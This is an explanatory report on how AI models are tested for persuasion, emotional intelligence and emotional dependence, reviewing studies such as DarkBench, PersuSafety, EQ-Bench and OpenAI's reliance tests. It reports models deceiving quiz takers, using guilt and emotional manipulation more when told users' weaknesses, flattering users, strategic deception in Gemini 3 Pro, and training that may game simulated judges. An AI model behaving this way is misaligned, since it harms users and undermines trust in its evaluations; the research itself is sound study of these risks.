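Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. The gap between the two looks real. On the minimum wage, for instance, Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is unlikely to be due to chance, although its lead of about 2 points over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

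The ranking also depends on the prompt. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the facts prompt. Averaging the two prompts puts Claude on top, but someone running a propaganda campaign would try several prompts and keep the best. Judged by their best prompts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally persuasive.

Claude's high rank may not extend to manipulation either. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested fifteen models and found that the later Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of five tests of rational persuasion. However, it ranked in the bottom two on all three of their reliable manipulation tests, largely because it declined to take part. Refusals hardly affected the Yale results, since the chatbots argued as instructed in all but one conversation.

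### Do facts always help?

In the UK study, the facts prompt made chatbots more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same wording and found no overall benefit. The prompt appeared to help Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. The UK researchers gave the facts prompt to every model in their later contest with human experts, so they may have underestimated OpenAI's models.

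To find out why, the Yale researchers had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with how much people were persuaded. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association with persuasion, while openly rebutting the user was associated with less persuasion. GPT-5 with the plain prompt suggested actions unusually often, which might explain its success.

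This analysis is much weaker evidence than the comparison of prompts. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but the chatbots chose their own tactics during the conversation. A chatbot may well suggest signing a petition because the user is already being persuaded, and start rebutting because the user is resisting. This study also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the UK study. The Yale results do show that the same prompt doesn't make every model as persuasive as it can be, so a test that uses only one prompt can rank models unfairly.

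### Real elections and paid persuaders

People's views on a policy may be easier to change than their choice of president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to an AI model could change people's choice of candidate during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 5,800 people took part, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research.

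The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, though Chen and colleagues object that the advertising figures came from earlier experiments with different participants. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots had the most effect on people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, and were more persuasive when they used facts than when they talked about personality. Some of their factual claims were wrong, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that accuracy was lower when the chatbots supported right-wing positions.

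These experiments show that chatbots can influence a real choice people face during a campaign. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and had agreed to listen. A voter who dislikes a candidate may never start such a conversation.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. A partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer the quiz taker to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

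People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude pushed it and 85% when a human did. For wrong answers, the rates were 46% with Claude and 35% with a human. Some people would have got those questions wrong anyway, but people deceived by Claude also scored lower than people who took the quiz alone. So a chatbot can mislead people into doing worse, which surveys of political opinion can't show.

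The quiz takers weren't allowed to look anything up, so they couldn't check what they were told. Claude's influence still faded as the quiz went on, while the human partners' influence didn't. An experiment with a single conversation would not show this decline. The researchers suggest that people trusted Claude less once they had seen that it was unreliable.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Results varied with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. The paper predates the 2026 experiments, in which newer models beat professional canvassers and debaters, so its findings apply more to older chatbots than to current ones. They are also a good reason not to judge all AI persuasion by one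 striking experiment.

### DarkBench and PersuSafety

DarkBench looks for "dark patterns", tricks in a product's design that work against its user, often for profit. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other models judge the replies. The prompts cover six faults:

- favouring the developer's own products
- posing as a friend to keep the user coming back
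- telling users what they want to hear
- claiming human feelings or experiences
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewriting it

On average, the models showed the fault being tested in 48% of replies. Changing the meaning of a text was the most common fault, at 79%, and flattery the least common, at 13%. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these faults, so the figures don't measure how often users encounter them.

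The main weakness is that the overall score mixes very different faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, 30%, but changed the meaning of texts in 84% of replies, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Helping with a crime counts as much as the other faults, even though it doesn't trick the user. The category scores are more useful than the average, but they cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

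In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used PersuSafety to test models over whole conversations. They gave eight models 472 unethical tasks, such as running a financial scam, and 100 harmless ones. Each model had up to 15 turns to persuade a simulated user. People checked whether the model refused, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the model's use of 15 unethical tactics, including deception, threats and guilt, from 0 to 2.

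Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the unethical tasks than any other model, but it used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. The researchers see this as a gap in safety training, since a model may learn to refuse bad requests without learning to behave well once it has accepted one. This explanation is plausible, but the test can't establish it because the tactics score covers only accepted tasks, so each model was scored on a different set. Claude also rated its own behavior, although its ratings were 92.6% accurate in human checks.

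The harmless tasks allow a better comparison, because the researchers varied what the model knew about the user. When they told Claude about a user's emotional weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Since this compares Claude with itself, differences in refusal between models can't explain the increases. They suggest that personal information can make a model more manipulative even if, as the UK study found, it adds little to the model's power to persuade.

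### What the specialist evaluators cover

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Google DeepMind used SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test to assess Gemini 3 Pro.

Scheming involves deception, but tests for it usually check whether a model hides what it has done, not whether it can change someone's opinions. Outside evaluators whom Google doesn't name found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but this doesn't show how well it could persuade a voter.

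It is unclear whether METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio has published a persuasion test of its own. None of them devised any of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared. One DarkBench author works at METR, but the benchmark came out of research events run by another group, Apart Research. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio may test persuasion privately for developers.

### Who pays, and who repeats the tests?

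Much of the money comes from public funds and from donors concerned about AI. The US National Science Foundation helped pay for PersuSafety, and the European Union, the Flemish government and Ghent University funded the comparison of nine tests. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the Yale experiments. The Long-Term Future Fund, another donor-backed fund, supported DarkBench. FAR.AI doesn't name a funder in its two posts about its evaluation.

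Grants like these usually pay for a study rather than permanent testing, and none of these groups appears to repeat its test on every major release. The Yale researchers tested two sets of models three months apart and called for continuous benchmarking, but a new round would need thousands more participants.

FAR.AI comes closest, having run two rounds of tests about six months apart. There are no known results from after February 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then. Effort is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since FAR.AI's code is public and Kowal and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to test a model through its developer's online service.

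## Who tests whether models understand emotions?

Most public tests of emotional intelligence in AI models come from psychologists, computer scientists and the benchmark developer Samuel Paech. Models easily beat the average person on exams written for people, but on tests built for chatbots, their ranking depends on which emotional skill the test measures. A limited search found no AI developer or government institute that publishes such a test as part of its pre-release checks, though xAI has advertised its score on Paech's benchmark.

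### Exams written for people

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on five published exams. Each question describes a situation and offers a choice of answers. Two exams ask what the person in the situation feels. The other three ask how best to deal with one's own or someone else's feelings.

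Each model took each exam ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who had taken the exams in earlier studies. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

The people the models were compared with were mostly students. Two of the human averages came from groups of 112 and 200 Australian undergraduates, and another came from 180 paid online workers. A gap of 25 percentage points is too large to be explained by undergraduates being bored, but it doesn't show that a model understands emotions better than a good counsellor does.

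Someone who answers at random would get 20% or 25% on four of the exams but 50% on the fifth, which is about regulating one's own emotions and gives half marks for one good choice out of two. The models did best on the fifth, with 86%.

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five exams. It produced 105 scenarios, and 434 people compared them with the originals to check that ChatGPT-4 hadn't just reworded the old ones. The raters saw no close resemblance to any original in 88% of the new scenarios.

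Another 467 people each took the old and new versions of one exam. The two versions were equally difficult, and people found them almost equally clear and realistic. People who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers call this strong, but it is rather low for two versions of the same exam.

Writing a good question is arguably better evidence of knowledge than answering one, because the writer also has to invent tempting wrong answers. But the researchers helped ChatGPT-4 by first giving it the right answers to the questions it had missed, and by refining their instructions until the new questions had the proper form.

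### What a right answer rests on

Suppose a colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the credit. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to their superior, resent it in silence or steal an idea back. The University of Geneva's press release about the study, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* (2025), gives talking to the superior as the best answer.

The reasoning is mostly practical. Silent resentment would change nothing, and stealing in return would put Michael in the wrong too. An argument might relieve his anger, but the colleague has already shown that he can't be trusted to give credit fairly, and only the superior can correct the record.

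This assumes that the superior is fair and that the office doesn't punish people who complain. In a workplace where going over a colleague's head counts as betrayal, the "right" answer could make things worse. A model trained on thousands of pages of career advice could also choose it without working out anything about Michael's feelings, which the question never mentions.

The right answers come from a panel of experts in some exams and from psychological theory in others. In one question, a man's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the choices include joy and relief. Appraisal theory links each emotion to how a person evaluates an event, and relief fits best because something bad has stopped. Joy presumably gets no marks, even though many people would feel it.

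### EQ-Bench

Paech designed EQ-Bench for language models. In the first version, from 2023, a model read a dialogue and rated how strongly a character felt various emotions. In *AttuneBench* (2026), Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues point out that scores on this version closely tracked scores on general reasoning tests, so the test may not have measured anything specific to emotions.

The current version, EQ-Bench 3, tests how a model handles difficult conversations. It has 45 scenarios, according to the *EQ-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores. Most are role-plays on subjects such as parenting, a relationship in trouble or tension at work, in which the model has to describe what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies. In other tasks, it analyses a transcript of other people talking.

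Most of the role-plays consist of three messages written in advance, so the other person's second message is the same whether the model's first reply was kind or insulting. This makes the test cheap to run and consistent, but unlike a real conversation.

An LLM judge, by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, either gives each model a score out of 100 or compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario. EQ-Bench lists eight qualities for the comparison, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the model supported or challenged the person appropriately. The public ranking converts these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An Elo rating has no maximum and is meaningful only relative to those of the other models in the ranking.

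According to EQ-Bench's documentation, scoring one model costs about $1.50 and the comparisons cost $10 to $20, so almost anyone can afford to run the test. A single judge may be biased, according to the same documentation. The software shortens long replies before comparing them, so that a model can't win by writing more.

Scores are easy to misread because users can choose a different judge. In one documentation example, Mistral Medium 3 judges a contest between itself and an older Mistral model, and wins 1273 to 1127. It may well be the better model, but this result can't establish that because the model judged itself.

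### EmoBench and Tencent's simulated user

*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the exams for people. A team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote its 400 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Some test whether a model understands an emotion, and others test whether it can apply that understanding. The test is scored with an answer key, so it doesn't need a judge.

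Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tests how a model talks to someone who is upset. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 conversations in which a second model plays a person who wants emotional support. The simulated person's "emotion" is a number that a language model calculates, and despite the test's name, the simulated person isn't known to feel anything.

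Each simulated person has a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. One may want only to be listened to, while another wants help with a moral dilemma. After every reply, the model playing the person works out how that person's mood would change, updates the mood score and writes the next message to match. A list of practical tips might raise one person's score and lower another's. The tested model's result is the average of the simulated people's final mood scores.

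In Tencent's ranking of 18 models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first with 79.9, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 68.2. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came last with 19.1.

### AttuneBench asks the users

Lubrano and colleagues built AttuneBench around real conversations. Two Californian companies, Pareto and Thoughtful, had 11 people hold 200 conversations with unnamed chatbots on assigned topics such as friends or money. The participants recorded their moods and, for each reply, noted what the chatbot had done and what they had wanted it to do. They then wrote their own ideal reply and compared it with two from the chatbot.

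The model being tested reads each conversation one turn at a time and tries to predict the participant's answers, so its predictions are compared with what the person who had the feelings said, not with the judgment of an expert or another model.

The 11 tested models scored between 50.1 (Grok 4) and 54.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) out of 100 overall, but differed much more on individual skills. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, but was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was the worst at predicting what participants had wanted the chatbot to do. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a slight tendency to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants.

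A model can therefore be good at one emotional skill and poor at another. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reached the same conclusion after testing perception, reasoning and interaction in Chinese and English. This is a good reason to distrust any single score for emotional intelligence.

AttuneBench also found that models were worse at tracking the moods of participants with a mental health diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pattern held for all 11 models. There were so few participants that a handful of them could account for this, and the mood questionnaire may suit some people less well. If the result holds up, it matters because people with anxiety or depression may be especially likely to seek comfort from a chatbot.

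The table shows the leading published result for each benchmark and the latest sign that it is still in use.

| Test | Run by | Where the score comes from | Leading published result | Latest sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench 3 | Samuel Paech | An LLM judge | Grok 4.1 Thinking: 1586, reported by xAI (November 2025) | Research paper, September 2026 |
| EmoBench | Tsinghua University and others | An answer key | No recent ranking found | Questions and code are public |
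| Sentient Agent as a Judge | Tencent | A simulated user's final mood | March 2025 GPT-4o: 79.9 (May 2025) | Research paper, September 2026 |
| AttuneBench | Pareto and Thoughtful | Participants' own answers | Claude Opus 4.6: 54.3 (May 2026) | Public leaderboard, May 2026 |

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) used both EQ-Bench 3 and Tencent's test, which shows that researchers still find them useful. It doesn't show that Paech or Tencent keeps adding new models to the rankings. The leading results in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they can't show which current model is best.

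### Does anyone test this before release?

No developer or government institute appears to publish a test of emotional intelligence as an ability among its checks on unreleased models. This finding is provisional because the search did not systematically cover system cards or government publications for tests of emotional skill, and those are the most likely places for such a test to appear. The search ran to early December 2026 and covered research papers, the benchmarks' own pages, a website that collects scores, and news coverage.

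A gap in testing would not be surprising, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't track emotional intelligence as a danger in their safety frameworks, and companies usually treat it as a selling point.

xAI is the clearest case of a developer quoting a public benchmark. When it launched Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, it posted that the model had "higher emotional intelligence, empathy, and interpersonal skills" and had scored 1586 on EQ-Bench. TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok 4.1 across Grok and X apps* reproduces the post. Somebody must have run the benchmark by launch day, so in a narrow sense this was a test before release. But xAI used the score as advertising, and there is no sign that the release depended on it.

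LLM Stats lists only two models in its EQ-Bench ranking, and xAI supplied both scores. Grok 4.1 Thinking leads the standard Grok 4.1 by one point.

xAI's safety report on the same model gave a less flattering picture. It showed a marked rise in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. The two results are compatible. EQ-Bench gives credit for challenging someone when the scene calls for it, but a model can do this in 45 role-plays and still flatter people elsewhere. xAI had also used other AI models to grade Grok's style and personality during training, which could have taught it to please an LLM judge.

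The company has since changed its sales pitch. In July 2026, it promoted Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Tencent is a partial exception to the finding, because it develops the Hunyuan models and also built a test of emotional support. But all 18 models in its published ranking came from other companies. Tencent may use the test on its own models privately.

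Other developers probably measure emotional skill too. In TechCrunch's *New data highlights the race to build more empathetic language models*, Paech said OpenAI's models had made significant progress over the previous six months. The founder of LAION, a group that releases open-source AI tools, told TechCrunch the big labs already had technology for recognising emotions. Companies are unlikely to work on such a skill without measuring it, but they may see no reason to publish the results.

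### Training for the test

A high score might mean only that a model has seen the questions before. The full question lists for three of Schlegel's five exams are online, and a model could have read them during training. But the models scored 86% on the exam about regulating one's own emotions, whose questions are copyrighted and harder to find. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because copyrighted text can still end up in training data. The new questions that ChatGPT-4 wrote would have been a better check, but only people answered them.

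Memorisation is less of a problem for Tencent's test because each conversation develops differently, but developers can still train a model to do well on it. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers rewarded it for improving a simulated user's mood. Ordinary training of this kind brought its score on Tencent's test to 72.0. Adjusting the practice conversations to the model's progress brought it to 79.2, close to the 79.9 that put GPT-4o first in 2025.

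The model also improved on two other measures of emotional skill, so it may have learned more than how to exploit the test. But one of those measures, *EIBench* (2026), also relies on a simulator. If the simulated people in both tests react in the same unrealistic ways, the model could learn to exploit those reactions and raise both scores without helping real users.

A model's score can also rise without training, because published scores reflect the instructions a model received as well as its ability. *ESC-Skills* (2026) gave models explicit guidance on emotional support. Qwen3.6-Plus's score on Tencent's test rose from 66.4 to 72.1, and its number of successful conversations rose from 13 to 31.

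### Can the judges be trusted?

LLM judges look more reliable than they are when testers report only how often the judges agree with people. Suppose a judge and a counsellor each rate half of all replies as good. They would agree half the time by chance, so an agreement rate of 80% is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 verdicts from 21 models and found that correcting for chance lowered their agreement scores by 33 to 41 percentage points.

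Some judges gave consistent verdicts partly because they favoured replies for their position, such as coming first, rather than their quality. A judge's rank among the 21 models also shifted by as much as 14 places between benchmarks, so how well a judge does on one kind of answer is a poor guide to how well it does on another. The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, which had been an earlier concern.

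In one check of Tencent's simulated user, Zhang and colleagues asked four people to read 100 excerpts and say whether the simulated person's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the model 85% of the time on average, and with one another 79% of the time. The simulated reactions therefore seem plausible to onlookers, but these onlookers were guessing about an invented character, and someone actually in distress might react differently.

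In another check, the mood scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships in counselling. This evidence is much weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-V3 both played the simulated person and filled in the questionnaire on that person's behalf, so the result mainly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with other models produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 or higher, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on one simulator. But the study of Reddit arguments described earlier found that models agree with one another much more than they agree with people, so several simulators could easily share the same mistake.

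It is harder to tell whether judges favour warm prose over useful help. Most of the top models on Tencent's test lean towards sympathy, while OpenAI's o3 and several other reasoning models concentrate on solving the problem. Sympathy may be what people in distress want, or only what a simulated person scores highly. EQ-Bench sensibly shows warmth as a separate score and leaves it out of the ranking, but the judge could still mistake a warm tone for empathy, which does count towards the ranking.

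AttuneBench provides a little more evidence. Lubrano and colleagues had a judge model grade the replies that each tested model drafted, and the grades were only weakly related to how well the models predicted what participants felt or wanted. Three models got better grades when they wrote out their reasoning, but they didn't get better at predicting which replies people preferred. This would make sense if the judge mostly rewarded polish. But no participant read the drafts, so the study can't show whether the judge was wrong.

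None of the four benchmarks measures how a real person feels after talking to the model being tested. AttuneBench comes closest, but its participants talked to other chatbots, and the tested models only read the transcripts. Lubrano and colleagues themselves warn against using the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release in safety-critical settings.

### Language, culture and voice

The right way to comfort someone varies between cultures, and each test reflects the people who made it. Schlegel's human averages for two exams came from students in Australia, and people in the UK and the US tried ChatGPT-4's new questions. AttuneBench's 11 participants were all native English speakers in the US. Tencent's test is in Chinese, as *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) notes, so its ranking may not apply to conversations in English.

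*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* translated its scenarios and then translated them back to make sure they meant the same thing in Chinese and English. This guards against bad wording, but even a perfect translation of Michael's question could have a different best answer in Beijing than in Geneva.

Text also leaves out much of what people use to recognise a feeling. "I'm fine" can mean the opposite when someone says it in a shaking voice. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) created *EmoBench-M* to test models that can process more than text. It ranges from recognising basic emotions to following them through a conversation and interpreting complicated social situations.

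*AEQ-Bench* (2026) tests empathy in speech. Models have to respond to a person's tone of voice as well as their words, and to judge how empathetic a spoken reply sounds without reading a transcript. Models trained to produce speech generally did better than those that produce only text. The models' ratings matched people's on the broad quality of a reply but were unreliable on finer points of vocal expression. A spoken version of EQ-Bench would therefore need human listeners for now, which would make it much slower and more expensive.

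### Does emotional skill make a model more persuasive?

There is very little direct evidence on whether emotional skill makes a model more persuasive. The most suggestive comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version scored 79.9 on Tencent's test, and the August 2024 version scored 31.8. The March version was also more persuasive in the UK experiments, but it made many more factual claims too, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell whether emotional skill or the extra claims made it more persuasive.

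Grok 4 came last in AttuneBench's overall ranking and was the least persuasive of the four models in Yale's November 2025 experiment. It is the only model that both studies tested, so this could easily be a coincidence.

Other findings suggest that emotional skill isn't essential. In the UK experiments, dense information persuaded people better than storytelling did. When researchers slowed the AI down, its ratings for argument fell much more than its ratings for understanding. If feeling understood were the main cause of persuasion, the AI should have kept more of its lead over expert debaters.

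Some researchers have tested models for theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, believes or wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) used a persuasion game called MindGames, which takes several steps to win. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title. Theory of mind overlaps with emotional intelligence but isn't the same, since a person can know what someone believes and still be bad at comforting them.

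These studies mostly involve short exchanges, often about politics or policy. Emotional skill may matter more in a romance scam, or in months of conversation with a lonely user, where the persuader first has to win someone's trust. It could also affect how a model persuades. For example, in the PersuSafety tests, Claude became more manipulative towards simulated users when it knew their weaknesses.

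Researchers could use the emotion-trained Qwen model to test whether emotional skill makes a model more persuasive. They could have the versions from before and after the training argue for the same positions with randomly assigned people, and limit both to the same number of factual claims. If the trained version changed more minds, its emotional skill would probably be the reason. The search found no published experiment of this kind.

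## Who tests for emotional dependence on chatbots?

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's replies encourage emotional reliance and has published scores for several recent models. Anthropic and xAI publish tests of related problems, such as how a model answers someone who is suicidal or delusional. These tests examine only what the model writes. To study the effects on users, which takes longer, the UK AI Security Institute and the MIT Media Lab, a US research laboratory, have each run experiments in which people talked to a chatbot regularly for four weeks.

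Testers first have to decide when fondness for a chatbot becomes a problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, defines dependency fairly narrowly. Calling a chatbot a friend doesn't count as dependency, and neither do long emotional conversations, provided the person still copes with daily life and has other support. The distinction is sensible, but a transcript seldom shows whether someone still sees their friends, so most tests look for warning signs in the model's replies.

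### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two tests that measured the change. The emotional-reliance test checks whether a reply breaks the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT or dependence on it. The mental-health test uses conversations in which the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. An LLM judge grades the replies in both tests, and the score is the share that don't break the rules.

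On emotional reliance, 50.7% of the August model's replies complied, compared with 97.6% of the October model's. On mental health, the score rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

The August scores were low partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The results show that the company fixed most of these known failures. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the August scores don't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies to attached users had been harmful.

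More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI teach its new model to recognise distress, respond with care and point people towards real-world support. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies about mental health and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test, bad replies about emotional reliance fell by 95%. The two comparisons used different prompts and different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated judge was lenient. Still, the clinicians' figure is probably the better guide to how much ChatGPT improved, because the automated test was drawn from known failures that OpenAI was trying to fix.

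The clinicians didn't always agree with one another either. They disagreed about whether a reply was desirable as much as 29% of the time.

### What "compliant" means

OpenAI writes the policy, picks the conversations and chooses the judge that decides whether a reply complies. A published score is better than none, but outsiders can't check whether the policy is strict enough. OpenAI also doesn't say in the addendum how closely the model's training resembled the tests. If it used a similar judge in training, the model may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular.

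Platformer quotes a reply that OpenAI offered as a good example. A user says they would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, and says they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it "easier or better than talking to people". Platformer objects that this question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. A tester who counts attempts to prolong a conversation would mark the reply down.

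OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in any given week, about 1.2 million people at the time. If OpenAI repeated this estimate using the same method, it could see whether attachment had become less common, which a compliance score can't measure.

### Longer conversations and younger users

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, in a statement quoted in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for OpenAI's August 2026 ChatGPT models, describes a more demanding test of emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over long conversations. A judge checks every reply, whereas the standard tests check only the last.

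In these conversations, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the rules on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI says this difference isn't statistically significant. Compliance on self-harm did fall significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and it promised to keep investigating the discrepancy.

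The 96.1% score may sound better than it is, because it counts replies rather than conversations. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the rules, 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one violation. The true share is probably lower because violations tend to cluster in a few conversations, and the simulated users are deliberately difficult. But someone becoming attached to a chatbot experiences the whole conversation, and OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations had no violations.

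The August card was also OpenAI's first to include separate tests for users under 18. With teenagers, the model is supposed to refuse romantic role-play, avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, and encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance, about the same as earlier models, but only 80.8% on eating disorders.

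GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories. OpenAI reports the largest gains in the categories for eating disorders and for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, and a smaller gain for emotional reliance. It built the safeguards for teenagers into Astra's post-training.

OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for teenagers switched on. In real use, those protections depend on OpenAI knowing or correctly predicting that the user is under 18, so the scores don't apply to a 15-year-old who is mistaken for an adult. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different cards, because it changes its policies, judges and test conversations. The drop from 97.6% in 2025 to 96.1% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse.

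### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's published work on users' wellbeing has concentrated on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Its results for the Claude 4.5 models show that testing only single messages can miss large differences between models. When a single message indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In longer conversations, the scores were 86% and 56%.

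Newer Claude models haven't improved steadily. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had got worse. It dealt with this mostly by changing the standing instructions Claude receives on claude.ai, its own website. Those instructions don't automatically apply to apps that other companies build on the same models, so the weakness may still affect those apps. Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor in tests that included user wellbeing, though Anthropic found that its replies were sometimes too long and detailed. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests, which include wellbeing, as mixed.

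Anthropic also funds outside research on the subject through a $5 million grant programme. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises applicants to measure needless refusals as well as harmful replies. This advice is especially useful for tests of emotional reliance, because a chatbot that turned away every lonely user would get a perfect score on a test that measured only whether it encouraged attachment.

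xAI measures how often Grok goes along with a user's delusions. An automated tool starts from scenarios written by people, then puts the model under pressure to agree with a false belief that the user won't give up. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 validated the delusion 2% of the time, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1 and 4% for Grok 4. As with its codeword game, xAI doesn't say how many conversations it ran, so the small gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 may be chance.

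xAI credits the improvement to training against sycophancy. Another of its tests gives less support for this explanation. It compares the model's replies to two users who ask the same question but hold opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens are real. The replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs for Grok 4.20 and 36% for Grok 4, so the newer model adjusts its answers to the user's beliefs about as often as before. It may simply have learned to stop at outright delusions, which would still be worth having.

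The Grok 4.20 card contains no test of emotional reliance. A delusion test is a poor substitute, because someone can depend heavily on a chatbot without believing anything false.

### INTIMA and ImpactBench

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, has a benchmark specifically for companionship, called *INTIMA*. To build it, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) chose 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 Reddit posts about ChatGPT that contained the word "companion". From these they identified behaviours such as giving the chatbot a name, turning to it in grief or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages showing 31 of these behaviours.

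Each tested model answers every message once. An LLM judge rates the answer for traits that reinforce companionship, including flattery, human-sounding emotions and questions that keep the user talking. It also looks for traits that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to other people.

All four models in the 2025 study reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma 3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist when a user treated it as a friend or lover. But when users revealed loneliness, grief or other vulnerabilities, it set as few boundaries as Gemma 3, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more.

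Kaffee and colleagues are most concerned that chatbots' boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Their concern is reasonable, but INTIMA can't measure whether a particular person needed a boundary. Someone who has just lost a parent may want sympathy first and advice about counselling later, and INTIMA tests only one reply, so it would miss the later advice.

Other researchers still use INTIMA. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced the single judge with a panel of three. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, which suggests that the judges are consistent but does not show that they are accurate.

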